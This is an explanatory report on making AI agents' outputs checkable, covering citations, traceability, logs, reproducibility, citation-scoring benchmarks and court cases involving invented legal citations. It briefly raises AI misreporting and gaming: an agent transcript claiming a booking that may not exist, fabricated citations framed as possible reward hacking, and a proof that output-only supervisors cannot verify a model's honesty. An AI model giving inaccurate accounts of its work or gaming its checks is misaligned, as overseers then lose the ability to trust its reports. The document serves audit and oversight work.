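# Making AI outputs checkable: evidence, traceability, logging and reproducibility for audits and incident reviews

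## What makes an AI output checkable

Organisations use large language models, which are programs that generate text, to write software, summarise records, research the law and recommend decisions about people. Someone then has to decide whether to act on the text. An output is verifiable if a named reviewer can check it against evidence and records, with a stated amount of effort, without trusting whoever produced it. Verifiability matters more as agents spread. Agents are language models that use tools over several steps to complete a task. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) argue in *LEDGER* that as agents do more work faster, the bottleneck shifts from producing outputs to auditing them.

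Accountants needed checkable information long before AI reviewers did. The conceptual framework of the IFRS Foundation, the body behind the international accounting standards, defines information as verifiable when "different knowledgeable and independent observers could reach consensus" that it depicts something faithfully, even if they do not agree completely. An auditor can verify directly, by counting the cash, or indirectly, by checking the inputs to a calculation and redoing it with the same method. Similarly, a reviewer of an AI output can open the source behind a statement or run the model again on its recorded inputs. Rerunning works less well for AI because a language model, unlike an inventory formula, often gives different answers to the same inputs.

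### How a model, and then an agent, produces an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software picks either the most likely token or one drawn partly by chance, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the model generates a special end marker. The starting text contains the user's question, preceded by a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the software adds silently.

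The loop that generates tokens does not look anything up. It produces true sentences, false sentences and citations by the same procedure.

In retrieval, a search system finds passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, so the model can draw on documents that were not in its training data. A reviewer can open these passages, though the model may still ignore or misread them. In a tool call, which is more general, the model generates a request in an agreed format, such as a database query. The scaffold (the code around the model that builds its inputs, calls its tools and passes on its outputs) runs the request and adds the result to the text.

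An agent repeats this, typically in a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing the result. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a short run in which an agent is asked what device, apart from the Apple Remote, can control the program the remote was made for. The agent searches for the remote and finds the program's name, Front Row. It then searches for "Front Row" and gets no exact match, so it picks "Front Row (software)" from the suggestions. After searching again, it answers "keyboard function keys". The answer does not show the failed search or the choice among suggestions.

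A trace records a run's tool calls, intermediate results and outputs. It can still mislead a reader who accepts the agent's claims about what it achieved without checking them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. The transcript may end with the agent's statement that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

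### The mortgage note, an invented example

This example and its figures are invented. A bank uses an AI agent to read mortgage applications and draft recommendations for a loan officer. The agent writes a note recommending that the bank decline one application. The note contains five statements and five citations to three documents.

| | Statement in the note | Document cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The applicant earns $6,000 a month before tax. | Application form |
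| 2 | The applicant's existing debts cost $900 a month. | Credit report |
| 3 | The applicant missed two debt payments in the past year. | Credit report |
| 4 | With the new mortgage payment of $1,800, debt would take 45% of income. | Application form |
| 5 | The bank lends only where that share is 40% or less. | Lending policy |

To write the note, the agent retrieved three documents: the application form from a search of the applicant's file, the lending policy from a search of the bank's policy library, and the credit report from a call to a credit bureau. The loan officer receives only the note, with no record of the searches, the call or their results.

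### Checkable by whom, against what, at what cost

The loan officer can open all three documents. The applicant has the form and can probably get the credit report, but can't check statement 5 because the lending policy is internal to the bank. The definition has to name a reviewer because the same text, with the same accuracy, can be more verifiable for one reader than for another.

Checking an output takes more than access to the documents. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) draws on older psychological research into how one member of a group convinces the others of a right answer. The conditions include enough information to reach a solution, listeners who know enough to recognise it, and enough time to demonstrate it. A reader of the note who does not know how banks work out a debt share cannot check statement 4, even with all three documents available.

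An audit also needs a definition of what counts as evidence, preferably set in advance. *PRIME* (2026) gives a strict version for agents that carry out reviews. A review program, fixed before the agent makes its first check, lists the combinations of evidence that would justify each possible conclusion. A ledger records each yes-or-no condition as established true, established false or unknown. The agent may report a conclusion only if the ledger meets the program's requirements for it. Anyone who has the program and the ledger can repeat the comparison without trusting the agent. However, the comparison doesn't test whether the recorded evidence is accurate, so statement 1 still passes if the applicant overstated their income on the form.

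In *From Output Quality to Auditability*, Qian and Ge (2026) want the rules of a check declared beforehand, because a scientist may care most about reproducing a result, while a regulator may care most about where it came from. Two auditors who disagree can then tell whether they disagree about the output or about the standard.

Qian and Ge divide the effort of verification into putting an output into checkable form, running the checks, and finding out how far to trust the checks. In their example, which uses made-up numbers, an agent reports a score of 58.1 on a mathematics test against a baseline of 52.3. Both scores are correct, but they come from different versions of the test data, so the claimed gain of 5.8 points is unsound. A reviewer who reruns the method uses about 40 minutes of processor time, gets 58.1 again and misses the flaw, while one who compares the two configurations side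 by side spots the mismatch in about three seconds. Statement 4 in the mortgage note has the same structure, since it depends on statements 1 and 2 as well as on the document it cites.

If an organisation doesn't record the information needed to check an AI output, someone else has to work out what is missing. The IFRS Foundation observes that when a company leaves needed information out of its accounts, the users pay to obtain it elsewhere or to estimate it. Similarly, when a bank's AI agent keeps no records, the loan officer or whoever has to sort out a complaint must find or estimate the missing information.

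### Accuracy, explanations and confidence scores

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a system gives the right answer, usually on a test set for which people have already written down the answers. It describes the system over many cases, but a reviewer has to judge a single case. If the bank's agent was right on 98 of its last 100 applications, the officer still cannot tell whether this note is one of the two errors. Without the citations, all five statements could still be true, but the officer would have no stated place to check them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that even a correct final answer does not show which evidence supported it or whether the tool calls behind it were justified. An output can also be wrong but easy to check, in which case the reviewer can find the error with little effort.

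An explanation describes how a system reached an answer, or might have reached it. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help in decision-making only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. They give the example of a maze. If the system answers only that a path to the exit exists, a person must either trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws the path, the person can check the answer by tracing it, although a broken path does not prove that no good one exists. Highlighting the words that most influenced a system's classification of a film review does not allow the same check, because those words can look sensible even when the classification is wrong.

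Fok and Weld tabulated 29 experimental tasks from published studies. Person and system together did better than either alone in all five tasks where the explanation allowed a check. They did not in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three the gain also appeared when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves when the results were already published, so the table illustrates their theory more than it tests it. The practical lesson still holds, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies it by asking what an explanation lets the reviewer check that was previously unavailable or took too much effort.

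A confidence score is a number, often generated by the model itself, for the probability that its answer is right. Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of answers given 0.8 are right. Even well-calibrated scores may not separate right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the extreme example of a model that is right 80% of the time and scores every answer 0.8. Its calibration error is zero, but its right and wrong answers have identical scores. Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee better calibration, since the most accurate of the 15 models tested on 200 questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated.

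A good score would still help the bank's limited staff decide which notes to read first, but it gives the officer no record to open and check. There is also a theoretical reason to want more than the model's own words. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves, under explicit formal assumptions, that a supervisor who sees only output text and has limited capacity to check cannot verify whether a model is honest about what it knows.

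### Four questions to ask of the note

Evidence grounding lets a reviewer check whether an output is supported by tying each statement to a source the reviewer can open. Researchers have built scores for how well citations support the statements they are attached to. The officer can do much of this check with only the note and the documents it cites. Statements 1, 2, 3 and 5 each need one look at one document. Statement 4 needs some arithmetic: $900 plus $1,800 is $2,700, which is 45% of $6,000. But the officer cannot learn this way whether the agent relied on the documents it cites. Wang and colleagues class a generated citation as a declaration by the agent, the weakest kind of link between an output and its source. They also distinguish support from influence, because a tool's output can sway a decision without justifying it.

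Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to the inputs, steps, versions and approvals that led to it. The note gives only three document titles, so the officer cannot see which edition of the lending policy the search returned, what else came back with it, which model wrote the text, or what the system prompt told the model about borderline cases. If the bank raised its limit from 40% to 45% last month and the search returned the old edition, the recommendation is wrong even though statement 5 matches its source.

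To find out what happened, a reviewer needs a complete log. This is a record made at the time that lets an outsider reconstruct what the system received, did and returned, and how it was configured. The bare note leaves out the two searches and the bureau call. An agent could have written the same five sentences after calling the bureau twice, getting two different reports and using the worse one.

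Reproducibility is the ability to re-run a recorded case with its recorded inputs and see whether the same output follows. The officer has no recorded inputs, so cannot re-run the case. Even with them, a single run would show little about whether the output would recur, because outputs vary between runs, partly because the model chooses tokens with some randomness. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate on a task would get through three attempts without a failure only about 42% of the time.

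So the bare note lets its reader answer one question of the four, and only a reader who can open the documents.

### Audits and incident reviews

The other three questions matter most to outsiders who come in later. An external audit is an examination by someone independent of both the provider, which supplies the AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. The auditor starts from a rule and checks whether the system followed it, sometimes because the law requires an audit. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes auditing as using the available evidence to reconstruct behaviour, check it against policy and assign responsibility. It defines auditability as the system property that makes this possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions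 and actions during and after a run.

Suppose the bank requires a person to approve every search of an applicant's file. An auditor who has only the note cannot tell whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues give such cases a separate verdict, "undecidable", and show that one field missing from the record is enough to produce it, however many other events the log contains.

An incident review works backwards from harm to its causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, define an incident as an event that involves the use of an agent and directly or indirectly causes harm. They trace incidents to how developers built the system, the conditions it encountered in use, and errors in how the agent understood or carried out its task. To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information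 about its tools.

Suppose the applicant complains, and it turns out that the credit bureau returned the file of someone else with the same name. Every statement in the note matches its source. But the note doesn't include the request the agent sent to the bureau, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether the agent left out the date of birth or sent both name and date of birth and the bureau made the mistake.

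## Why high-stakes tasks need more than an accurate model

If a credit bureau returns the wrong person's file, a mortgage applicant can lose a home, and it is no help to that applicant that the bank's agent was right about everyone else. A high-stakes task is one in the top tier of consequence, where a single wrong output can cause serious or irreversible harm. The argument that such tasks need evidence grounding and traceability, as well as an accurate model, runs as follows:

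1. An average error rate does not show which outputs are wrong.
2. In a high-stakes task, each output matters by itself.
3. Some person or organisation must answer for each output.
4. So whoever answers for an output must be able to check it, and to find out how it came about if it turns out to be wrong.

### From error rates to checkable outputs

As the mortgage example showed, the loan officer can't tell from the agent's past accuracy or confidence scores whether the note in hand is wrong. This hardly matters in many tasks, such as recommending films, where good results make up for a bad one. But a correct mortgage decision doesn't help a different applicant who got a wrong one. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), marks legal work on this principle. In its version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, agents do 120 tasks from 24 practice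 areas. If their work contains one material hallucination, meaning invented content that matters to the result, it gets no credit even if it meets every marking criterion.

Courts hold people responsible for such content, whatever software they used. *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), from the Supreme Court of Georgia, is a detailed example. Hannah Payne, sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, asked for a new trial. A prosecutor used AI software to write briefs opposing her request and to draft an order for the trial judge, and did not check the citations. The judge denied the new trial in an order that was largely the prosecutor's work and cited cases that do not exist or do not support the point. The Supreme Court threw out the order and suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months. Its rules do not prohibit responsible use of AI, but under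 them lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

How far up the responsibility goes is less clear. The Georgia majority also admonished the district attorney's office, but two justices dissented on that point, reasoning that a district attorney must be able to rely on staff. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over false AI citations, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. One of them had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for it, and the judge fined only the other two. Larger British banks with approved internal models have to settle the question in advance. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) require them to name a senior manager responsible for the whole framework. Their boards and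 senior managers stay responsible even for models the bank buys.

Answering for errors just by paying for them, without being able to check outputs, works badly if money cannot repair the harm or if the injured person never learns of the error and so never claims. An applicant who gets a refusal letter, for example, may well assume that the bank had its facts right. Paying without checking may be reasonable for an error such as a wrongly charged late fee.

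Traceability matters because finding an error does not always reveal its cause. The Georgia justices could see that the order was wrong by looking up the cases, but they could not see how the false cases had got into it. At oral argument, the prosecutor said she did not believe her draft had contained them, and that the draft had later changed. The court had to order a written explanation and the prosecution's communications with the trial court. The prosecutor then acknowledged that she had not verified the AI-generated citations in the proposed order. A record of who wrote and changed each version could have shown where the false cases came from without further filings.

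### What checking costs

As an illustration, suppose the bank's agent writes 10,000 notes a year and 2% are wrong, but nobody knows which 200. Suppose also that checking a note against its sources takes a reviewer 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, while redoing the work from scratch takes 60 minutes and catches them all.

| What the bank does | Hours a year | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
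| Checks nothing | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Checks a random tenth against sources | 83 | 16 | 184 |
| Checks every note against sources | 833 | 160 | 40 |
| Redoes every note | 10,000 | 200 | 0 |

The random sample gives the bank an estimate of its error rate but leaves nearly all the errors in use. Checking everything against sources takes about 5.2 hours for each error caught. Redoing everything also removes the last 40 errors, but takes about 229 extra hours for each. The reduction from 60 minutes to 5 depends on grounding, because a reviewer without citations has to find the evidence before reading it.

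The 40 remaining errors are unlikely to be a random selection. Some will be cases like the mixed-up credit file, where the note matches its source but the source is wrong.

A better model makes full checking harder to justify. If only 0.2% of notes are wrong, the same 833 hours of checking will catch 16 errors, at about 52 hours each. That is too long to spend finding a badly worded newsletter, but it may be worth it to find a wrong drug dose or a wrongful refusal of a mortgage. So as accuracy improves, checking every output is worthwhile for fewer tasks, mainly those where one error does the most damage.

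### How often current models guess

An error is easier to deal with if the model admits that it doesn't know. The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures how often models do so. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields that include law, health and business. Artificial Analysis defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so partial answers and refusals lower the rate. It therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, not the share of all answers that are wrong.

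In November 2026 the firm reported this rate as 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These differences are large enough to matter when an organisation chooses a model.

A model with high accuracy can still have a high rate of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy on the current version, at 79%, and the best net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers were wrong and about 9% were partial or missing. Its rate was therefore more than 50%. A model can also keep its rate low by declining most questions, so LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, may know little despite its rate of 8%.

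Progress has still been fast. When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three of the models it tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

The benchmark tests what models remember. An agent that can look things up has an advantage, but retrieval does not eliminate hallucinations. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those tools are older than today's, so the figures are a poor guide to current rates.

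### Harm on record

Law has the fullest public record of harm from unsupported outputs. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. In December 2025 it held an estimated 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill (2026), a legal technology vendor, reported that it held 2,184 by 10 October 2026.

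Many of the entries involve people without a lawyer, but a growing number involve professionals. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. In at least three entries from April 2026, Charlotin lists the tool as a specialist legal product from LexisNexis or CoCounsel. We can't calculate an error rate from these counts because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. Some of the growth must also come from wider use of AI and from judges who now know what to look for.

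AI can invent more than case names. KANW (2026) reported that New Mexico's Supreme Court held a lawyer in contempt over an AI-written brief with fabricated witnesses and testimony. Errors can also reach rulings. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026 because it relied on authorities that do not exist. In an Indian insolvency case, a company director alleged that a tribunal had cited invented judgments when it admitted an infrastructure firm to bankruptcy proceedings. In May 2026, India's Supreme Court called for a sworn list of the disputed citations.

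Lawyers' errors come to light because an opponent has a reason to look up every cited case and courts publish what they find. Patients and mortgage applicants have no opponent checking the work in this way, so similar errors in medicine and lending may be going unnoticed, and lawyers are probably no more careless than doctors or bankers.

### Sorting tasks into tiers

Checking takes time, so an organisation needs a way to decide where to spend it. Banks already do this for their statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued in April 2026, bases a model's materiality on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the output, for example the size of a loan portfolio. Material models warrant rigorous oversight, but a bank may do little more than list and monitor the others. The guidance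 also warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misuses it.

British supervisors add a second rating for complexity, which covers factors such as the quality of the input data and how well people can understand how the model works. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants someone independent to reassess each model's tier, which limits the temptation to rate a model low to avoid work. Canada's version, OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), takes effect in May 2027. According to Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*, a model's rating will determine how often and how intensively an institution reviews it and what the institution must document.

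Language models do not fit these schemes well. The US guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast, although the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general risk-management duties still cover these systems. In Canada, institutions asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses, such as ChatGPT document summaries, from the requirements for high-risk models. In the letter accompanying *Guideline E-23*, Munipalle keeps the definition of a model broad and expects institutions to match their controls to the risk rating.

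The US guidance defines model risk by its financial consequences, so a large bank might treat a small mortgage programme as immaterial, even though the decision is just as serious for the applicant. Tiers for AI outputs should therefore rank tasks by the worst plausible harm from one wrong output, whoever suffers it. The EU's legal category of high-risk AI systems is also based on more than the company's own losses. The table below, which no regulator prescribes, applies the banks' method on that basis.

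| Tier | Example | Harm from one wrong output | What the tier should demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low | Ideas for a team event | Trivial, and easy to notice | No checks beyond the user's own judgement |
| 2. Moderate | Summary of an internal meeting | Some wasted time | A link to the source material; occasional sample checks |
| 3. Serious | Reply to a customer about a fee | Real but reversible loss | A source for each statement; a person checks those that affect the customer; a record of inputs and model version |
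| 4. High | Mortgage refusal, court filing, drug dose | Serious or irreversible | A source for each statement, which a named person opens before anyone acts; a traceable path and a complete log; recorded inputs for a re-run |

The tier depends on how the software is used. A meeting summary is in tier 2, but it moves to tier 4 if a manager relies on it to dismiss someone. An organisation that assigns tiers only once, when it buys a tool, will miss these changes.

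### Cost and delay

Even with tiers, 833 hours is about five months of one person's working time, so it is a serious objection that checking wastes the time AI was supposed to save. A partial answer is that skipping the check often shifts the work to someone else. A federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false AI citations, Law360 reported in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The Georgia court complained that the false citations had used up its time and kept it from deciding Payne's appeal.

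The objection is stronger when delay itself does harm. If a hospital has too few clinicians to check every output, patients may suffer more from waiting than from the errors. The bank guidance allows banks to use a model before validation is complete when the need is urgent, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. Clinicians could treat AI outputs in a similar way, checking the one or two statements on which the treatment depends before acting and the rest later. This is possible only if the sources and records already exist, so urgent cases need records as complete as any other, even if clinicians check less beforehand.

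### Citations that nobody opens

A citation helps only if someone opens it, and people often don't. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, the Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults for a month. They clicked a link inside the AI summary in 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

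Most web searchers have little at stake, so the 1% figure probably understates how often professionals check. But the Georgia prosecutor and the trial judge were professionals dealing with a murder conviction. Even a challenge does not always prompt a check. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes a lawyer whose opponent could not find two cited cases and said they were invented. The lawyer replied that both were "valid, published precedents" and supplied more citation details.

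In the bank example, if reviewers open the sources for only one note in four, they catch 40 errors and miss 160, while the bank believes that only 40 remain. Citations that nobody opens could be worse than none, because they increase trust in the notes without leading anyone to check them. This objection defeats a policy that requires only citations, but not the argument from stakes. Under that argument, the person answerable for the output must be able to check it, and the organisation must make sure that the check takes place.

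Rules can help with this. UNC Law Library notes a change to Florida's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. Signing off can also become a habit, so an organisation should measure whether its reviewers are checking the work. One way is to slip notes with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. The 80% in the bank example could then be measured rather than assumed.

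### Forecasts and judgements

Some outputs can't be checked against a source. No document records whether an applicant will still be repaying a loan in ten years, or whether a child is safe at home. A reviewer can check only the facts that went into such a judgement.

The usual way to test forecasts is to compare them with what later happened. Banks do this and call it back-testing, and the Federal Reserve guidance recommends comparing outputs with outcomes even for models that rest largely on expert judgement. But this measures average performance over many forecasts, and a good record does not show whether today's forecast is sound. For a single forecast, a reviewer can check only the inputs, the stated assumptions and the steps between them. The requirement for forecasts should therefore be weaker. The organisation should support the facts with evidence, label the judgement as a judgement,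 record how the system reached it, and name the person who adopted it. If that is not enough for the decision, the problem is relying on an unverifiable forecast, and a human forecaster would face it too.

### Code and proofs

In other fields, a reviewer can test the result directly and has little use for citations. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. It does not matter who or what wrote the proof, and a source for each line would add nothing. Tests check code in a similar way, but less completely, because they cover only the cases someone thought to include.

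This is an exception to the demand for sources, but it fits the definition of verifiability well because the reviewer trusts the checker rather than the producer. A person still has to check that the test measures the right thing. A flawless proof of a theorem slightly different from the intended one will pass, and so will code that meets its tests but not its users' needs. Test-writers also make mistakes. Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark for computer tasks, has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated programs for scoring them. Another benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, FrontierCode-AA 2.0, tests whether the maintainer of a real project would accept the agent's change.

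High-stakes code therefore still needs some traceability. If a hospital's dosing software passes its tests and then harms a patient, investigators will need to know which version passed, which tests it passed, and whether the hospital was running that version.

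## Checking that the cited sources support the output

A reviewer has to compare a mortgage note with its sources one statement at a time, because no proof checker can pass or fail it. This takes five steps: split the text into statements, find the citation for each, confirm that the cited source exists and opens, get the version that the model received, and decide whether that version supports the statement. A person can do all of this by hand, and for a high-stakes task a named person should. But researchers who test AI systems leave most of the work to software, often to a second language model called an automatic judge, and a bank with thousands of notes to check would do the same.

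### Statements and their citations

A statement is one factual assertion, small enough to judge as supported or unsupported. "The applicant earns $6,000 a month and missed two payments" contains two. If a reviewer judges them together and the source supports only the income, neither verdict fits well. Splitting too finely can remove context the reviewer needs. For example, a reviewer can't check "that share is 45%" until someone adds back what it is a share of.

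Some sentences need no source. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is a method for training deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. Its automatic judge checks whether each uncited sentence introduces a concrete claim, such as a number or a comparison. If one does, the missing citation scores zero. Introductions, transitions and summaries of statements already cited are exempt.

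Software can find links and numbered notes by their format alone, but it also has to decide how much text each one covers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. This rule matches how models tend to cite, but it can also pair a source with an unrelated sentence. For some models, the choice of rule greatly changes the results. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models support clinical claims with verbatim quotes, and counted citations under progressively looser matching rules. The share of claims with a citation rose from 48% under the tightest rule to 86% under the loosest for GPT-4.1-mini, but was 98% under both for Claude Opus 5.

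### References that do not exist

A model generates references the same way it generates other text, so a well-formed reference is no evidence that its source exists. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) extracted 40,840 references from text by models at different stages of training and looked them up in four academic indexes and a database of court decisions. On the first pass, 22% were real, 43% looked fabricated and 35% were unverifiable. The 43% is too high, because a gap in an index can make a real work look fabricated but not the reverse. A later stage of the study corrects for this. A reviewer who can't find a reference in one index should try another before calling it fake.

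In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked web addresses by requesting each one. If the request failed, they looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the address as a real page that had gone offline if it had an archived copy, and as invented if it didn't.

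They applied this to about 23,000 addresses from ten commercial models and agents of 2024 and 2025. Between 3% and 13% of each system's addresses were invented, and between 5% and 18% did not open. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented the fewest and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent the most. For OpenAI's research agent, 10.1% of addresses did not open, but most of these had once led to real pages, and only 3.5% of all its addresses were invented. In a separate test across 32 fields, 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's addresses failed in mathematics and 17% in healthcare. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" pages were probably real.

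Models can now avoid most dead links by using a link checker while answering. When Rao and colleagues gave three models such a tool, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits. The model must also be capable enough to act on the checker's results. The much smaller GPT-5 nano called the checker but kept proposing addresses that it had flagged.

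### The version the model received

A cited document may have changed since the model received it. Suppose the bank raises its lending limit from 40% to 45% a week after its agent writes the note. An officer who opens the current policy will find 45% and mark a correct citation as wrong. The bank can prevent this if its scaffold saves a dated copy of each document when retrieving it.

The copy should also show how much of the document reached the model, because a reviewer who has only the full document can't tell whether the model saw only its opening lines. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, varied this amount for a small model that runs on a laptop. The cited source supported 45% of the model's cited claims when the model received 400 characters of each source its search found, and 58% when it received 1,500 characters.

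If a cited page won't load, the reviewer has learned nothing about the statement. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark that compares research reports, instructs its judge not to treat a failed download as a contradiction. Onweller and colleagues use a stricter judge, which gives zero when the source contradicts the facts and also when the facts are absent or uncertain. Their scores therefore mix proven errors with cases where the judge could not find a supporting passage.

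### Deciding whether the source supports the statement

A source entails a statement if nobody could accept the source and consistently deny the statement. This requires much more than that the two be about the same subject. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, with a link to a calculus textbook. The link works and the book covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums.

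*CompareDR* allows five verdicts: supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. The verdict is "partial" when a source supports only one component of a statement. The judge has to keep the statement's dates, conditions and denominators, so a figure for 2023 does not support a claim about 2025. The judge may combine several sources but may not supply a missing premise.

It also gives a separate verdict on whether the statement is true, using any evidence available, but extra evidence cannot make a bad citation pass. This separation is useful in the bank because an officer who knows that a statement is right may be tempted to pass its citation, leaving the next reader with a source that doesn't support it.

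### Citation recall and citation precision

The usual scores go back to ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Gao and colleagues, which Chaganti credits with citation precision and recall for individual claims. Under its definitions:

- **Citation recall** is the share of statements that their cited sources, taken together, fully support. A statement with no citation counts as a failure.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that contribute. A citation contributes if its statement has full support and the citation isn't redundant. It is redundant if it does not support the statement alone and the remaining citations still support the statement without it.

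Suppose the bank's agent writes a new version of the note, in which source 1 is the application form, source 2 the credit report and source 3 the lending policy. This time the credit report shows only one missed payment.

| | Statement | Sources cited | Do they support it? | Citations that contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The applicant earns $6,000 a month before tax. | 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
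| B | With the new mortgage payment of $1,800, debt would take 45% of income. | 1 and 2 | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
| C | The bank lends only where that share is 40% or less. | 3 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| D | The applicant missed two debt payments in the past year. | 2 | No | 0 of 1 |
| E | The applicant started the current job four months ago. | None | No citation | None to count |

Three of the five statements have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the five citations contribute, so precision is 80%. Statement B needs both its sources because the form gives the income and the new payment, while the credit report gives the existing debts of $900. In the original note it cited only the form, so it would have failed the support check.

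An agent could raise its recall by attaching all three documents to every statement. If the form confirms E, recall would rise to 4/5. But only 5 of the 15 citations would contribute, so precision would fall to 33%, and the officer would have to search three documents for each fact.

Other benchmarks use similar names for different formulas. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a judge extracts every pair of statement and web address, merges pairs that report the same fact from the same page, and checks each remaining pair separately. The benchmark reports citation accuracy, which is the share of pairs that pass, and the average number of effective citations per task. A strict judge would fail both of B's pairs, since neither document is enough alone, and E would not appear among the pairs, so the note's citation accuracy would be 2/5. The precision check in *DEEPRUBRIC* requires only that the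 source support some key points of the statement. Even D could pass that check, and the note would then score 100%. Chaganti uses "citation recall" to mean the share of an expected list of sources that the agent cited.

A citation score means little without its formula. Even with the formula, the officer needs the individual verdicts more than any average, because D may be the reason for the refusal.

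### What recent tests found

In a study published in May 2026, Onweller and colleagues gave 130 research questions to 14 models with web search, then checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the claims it was cited for. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. But the pages supported the claims in only 39% of cases for GPT-5 Mini, 48% for GPT-5.4 and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest of the group. A reader who only checks that a few links lead to relevant pages therefore learns little about whether those pages support the claims.

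More searching made the results worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models and measured the share of citations whose page backed the facts:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

They attribute the fall to information overload, but part of it may come from the scoring. Their judge looks at one source at a time, so a sentence that combines several sources can fail in the way B does, and an agent that reads more probably writes more such sentences. The scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so neither would have alerted a reader to the decline.

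*DRACO* (2026), from the AI search company Perplexity, assesses citations mainly by whether a report cites the primary documents that an expert would expect. It has 100 research tasks derived from real user requests, and experts wrote an average of 39 marking criteria for each. About five of these concern citations. In February 2026, scores on the citation criteria ranged from 42% to 65%. Perplexity's own system scored highest, and Claude Opus 4.5, which did best in the test by Onweller and colleagues, scored lowest. The agent setups differed, but the reversal may also reflect what each test measures, since a report can back up every sentence with secondary sources and still omit the documents that an expert would want to read.

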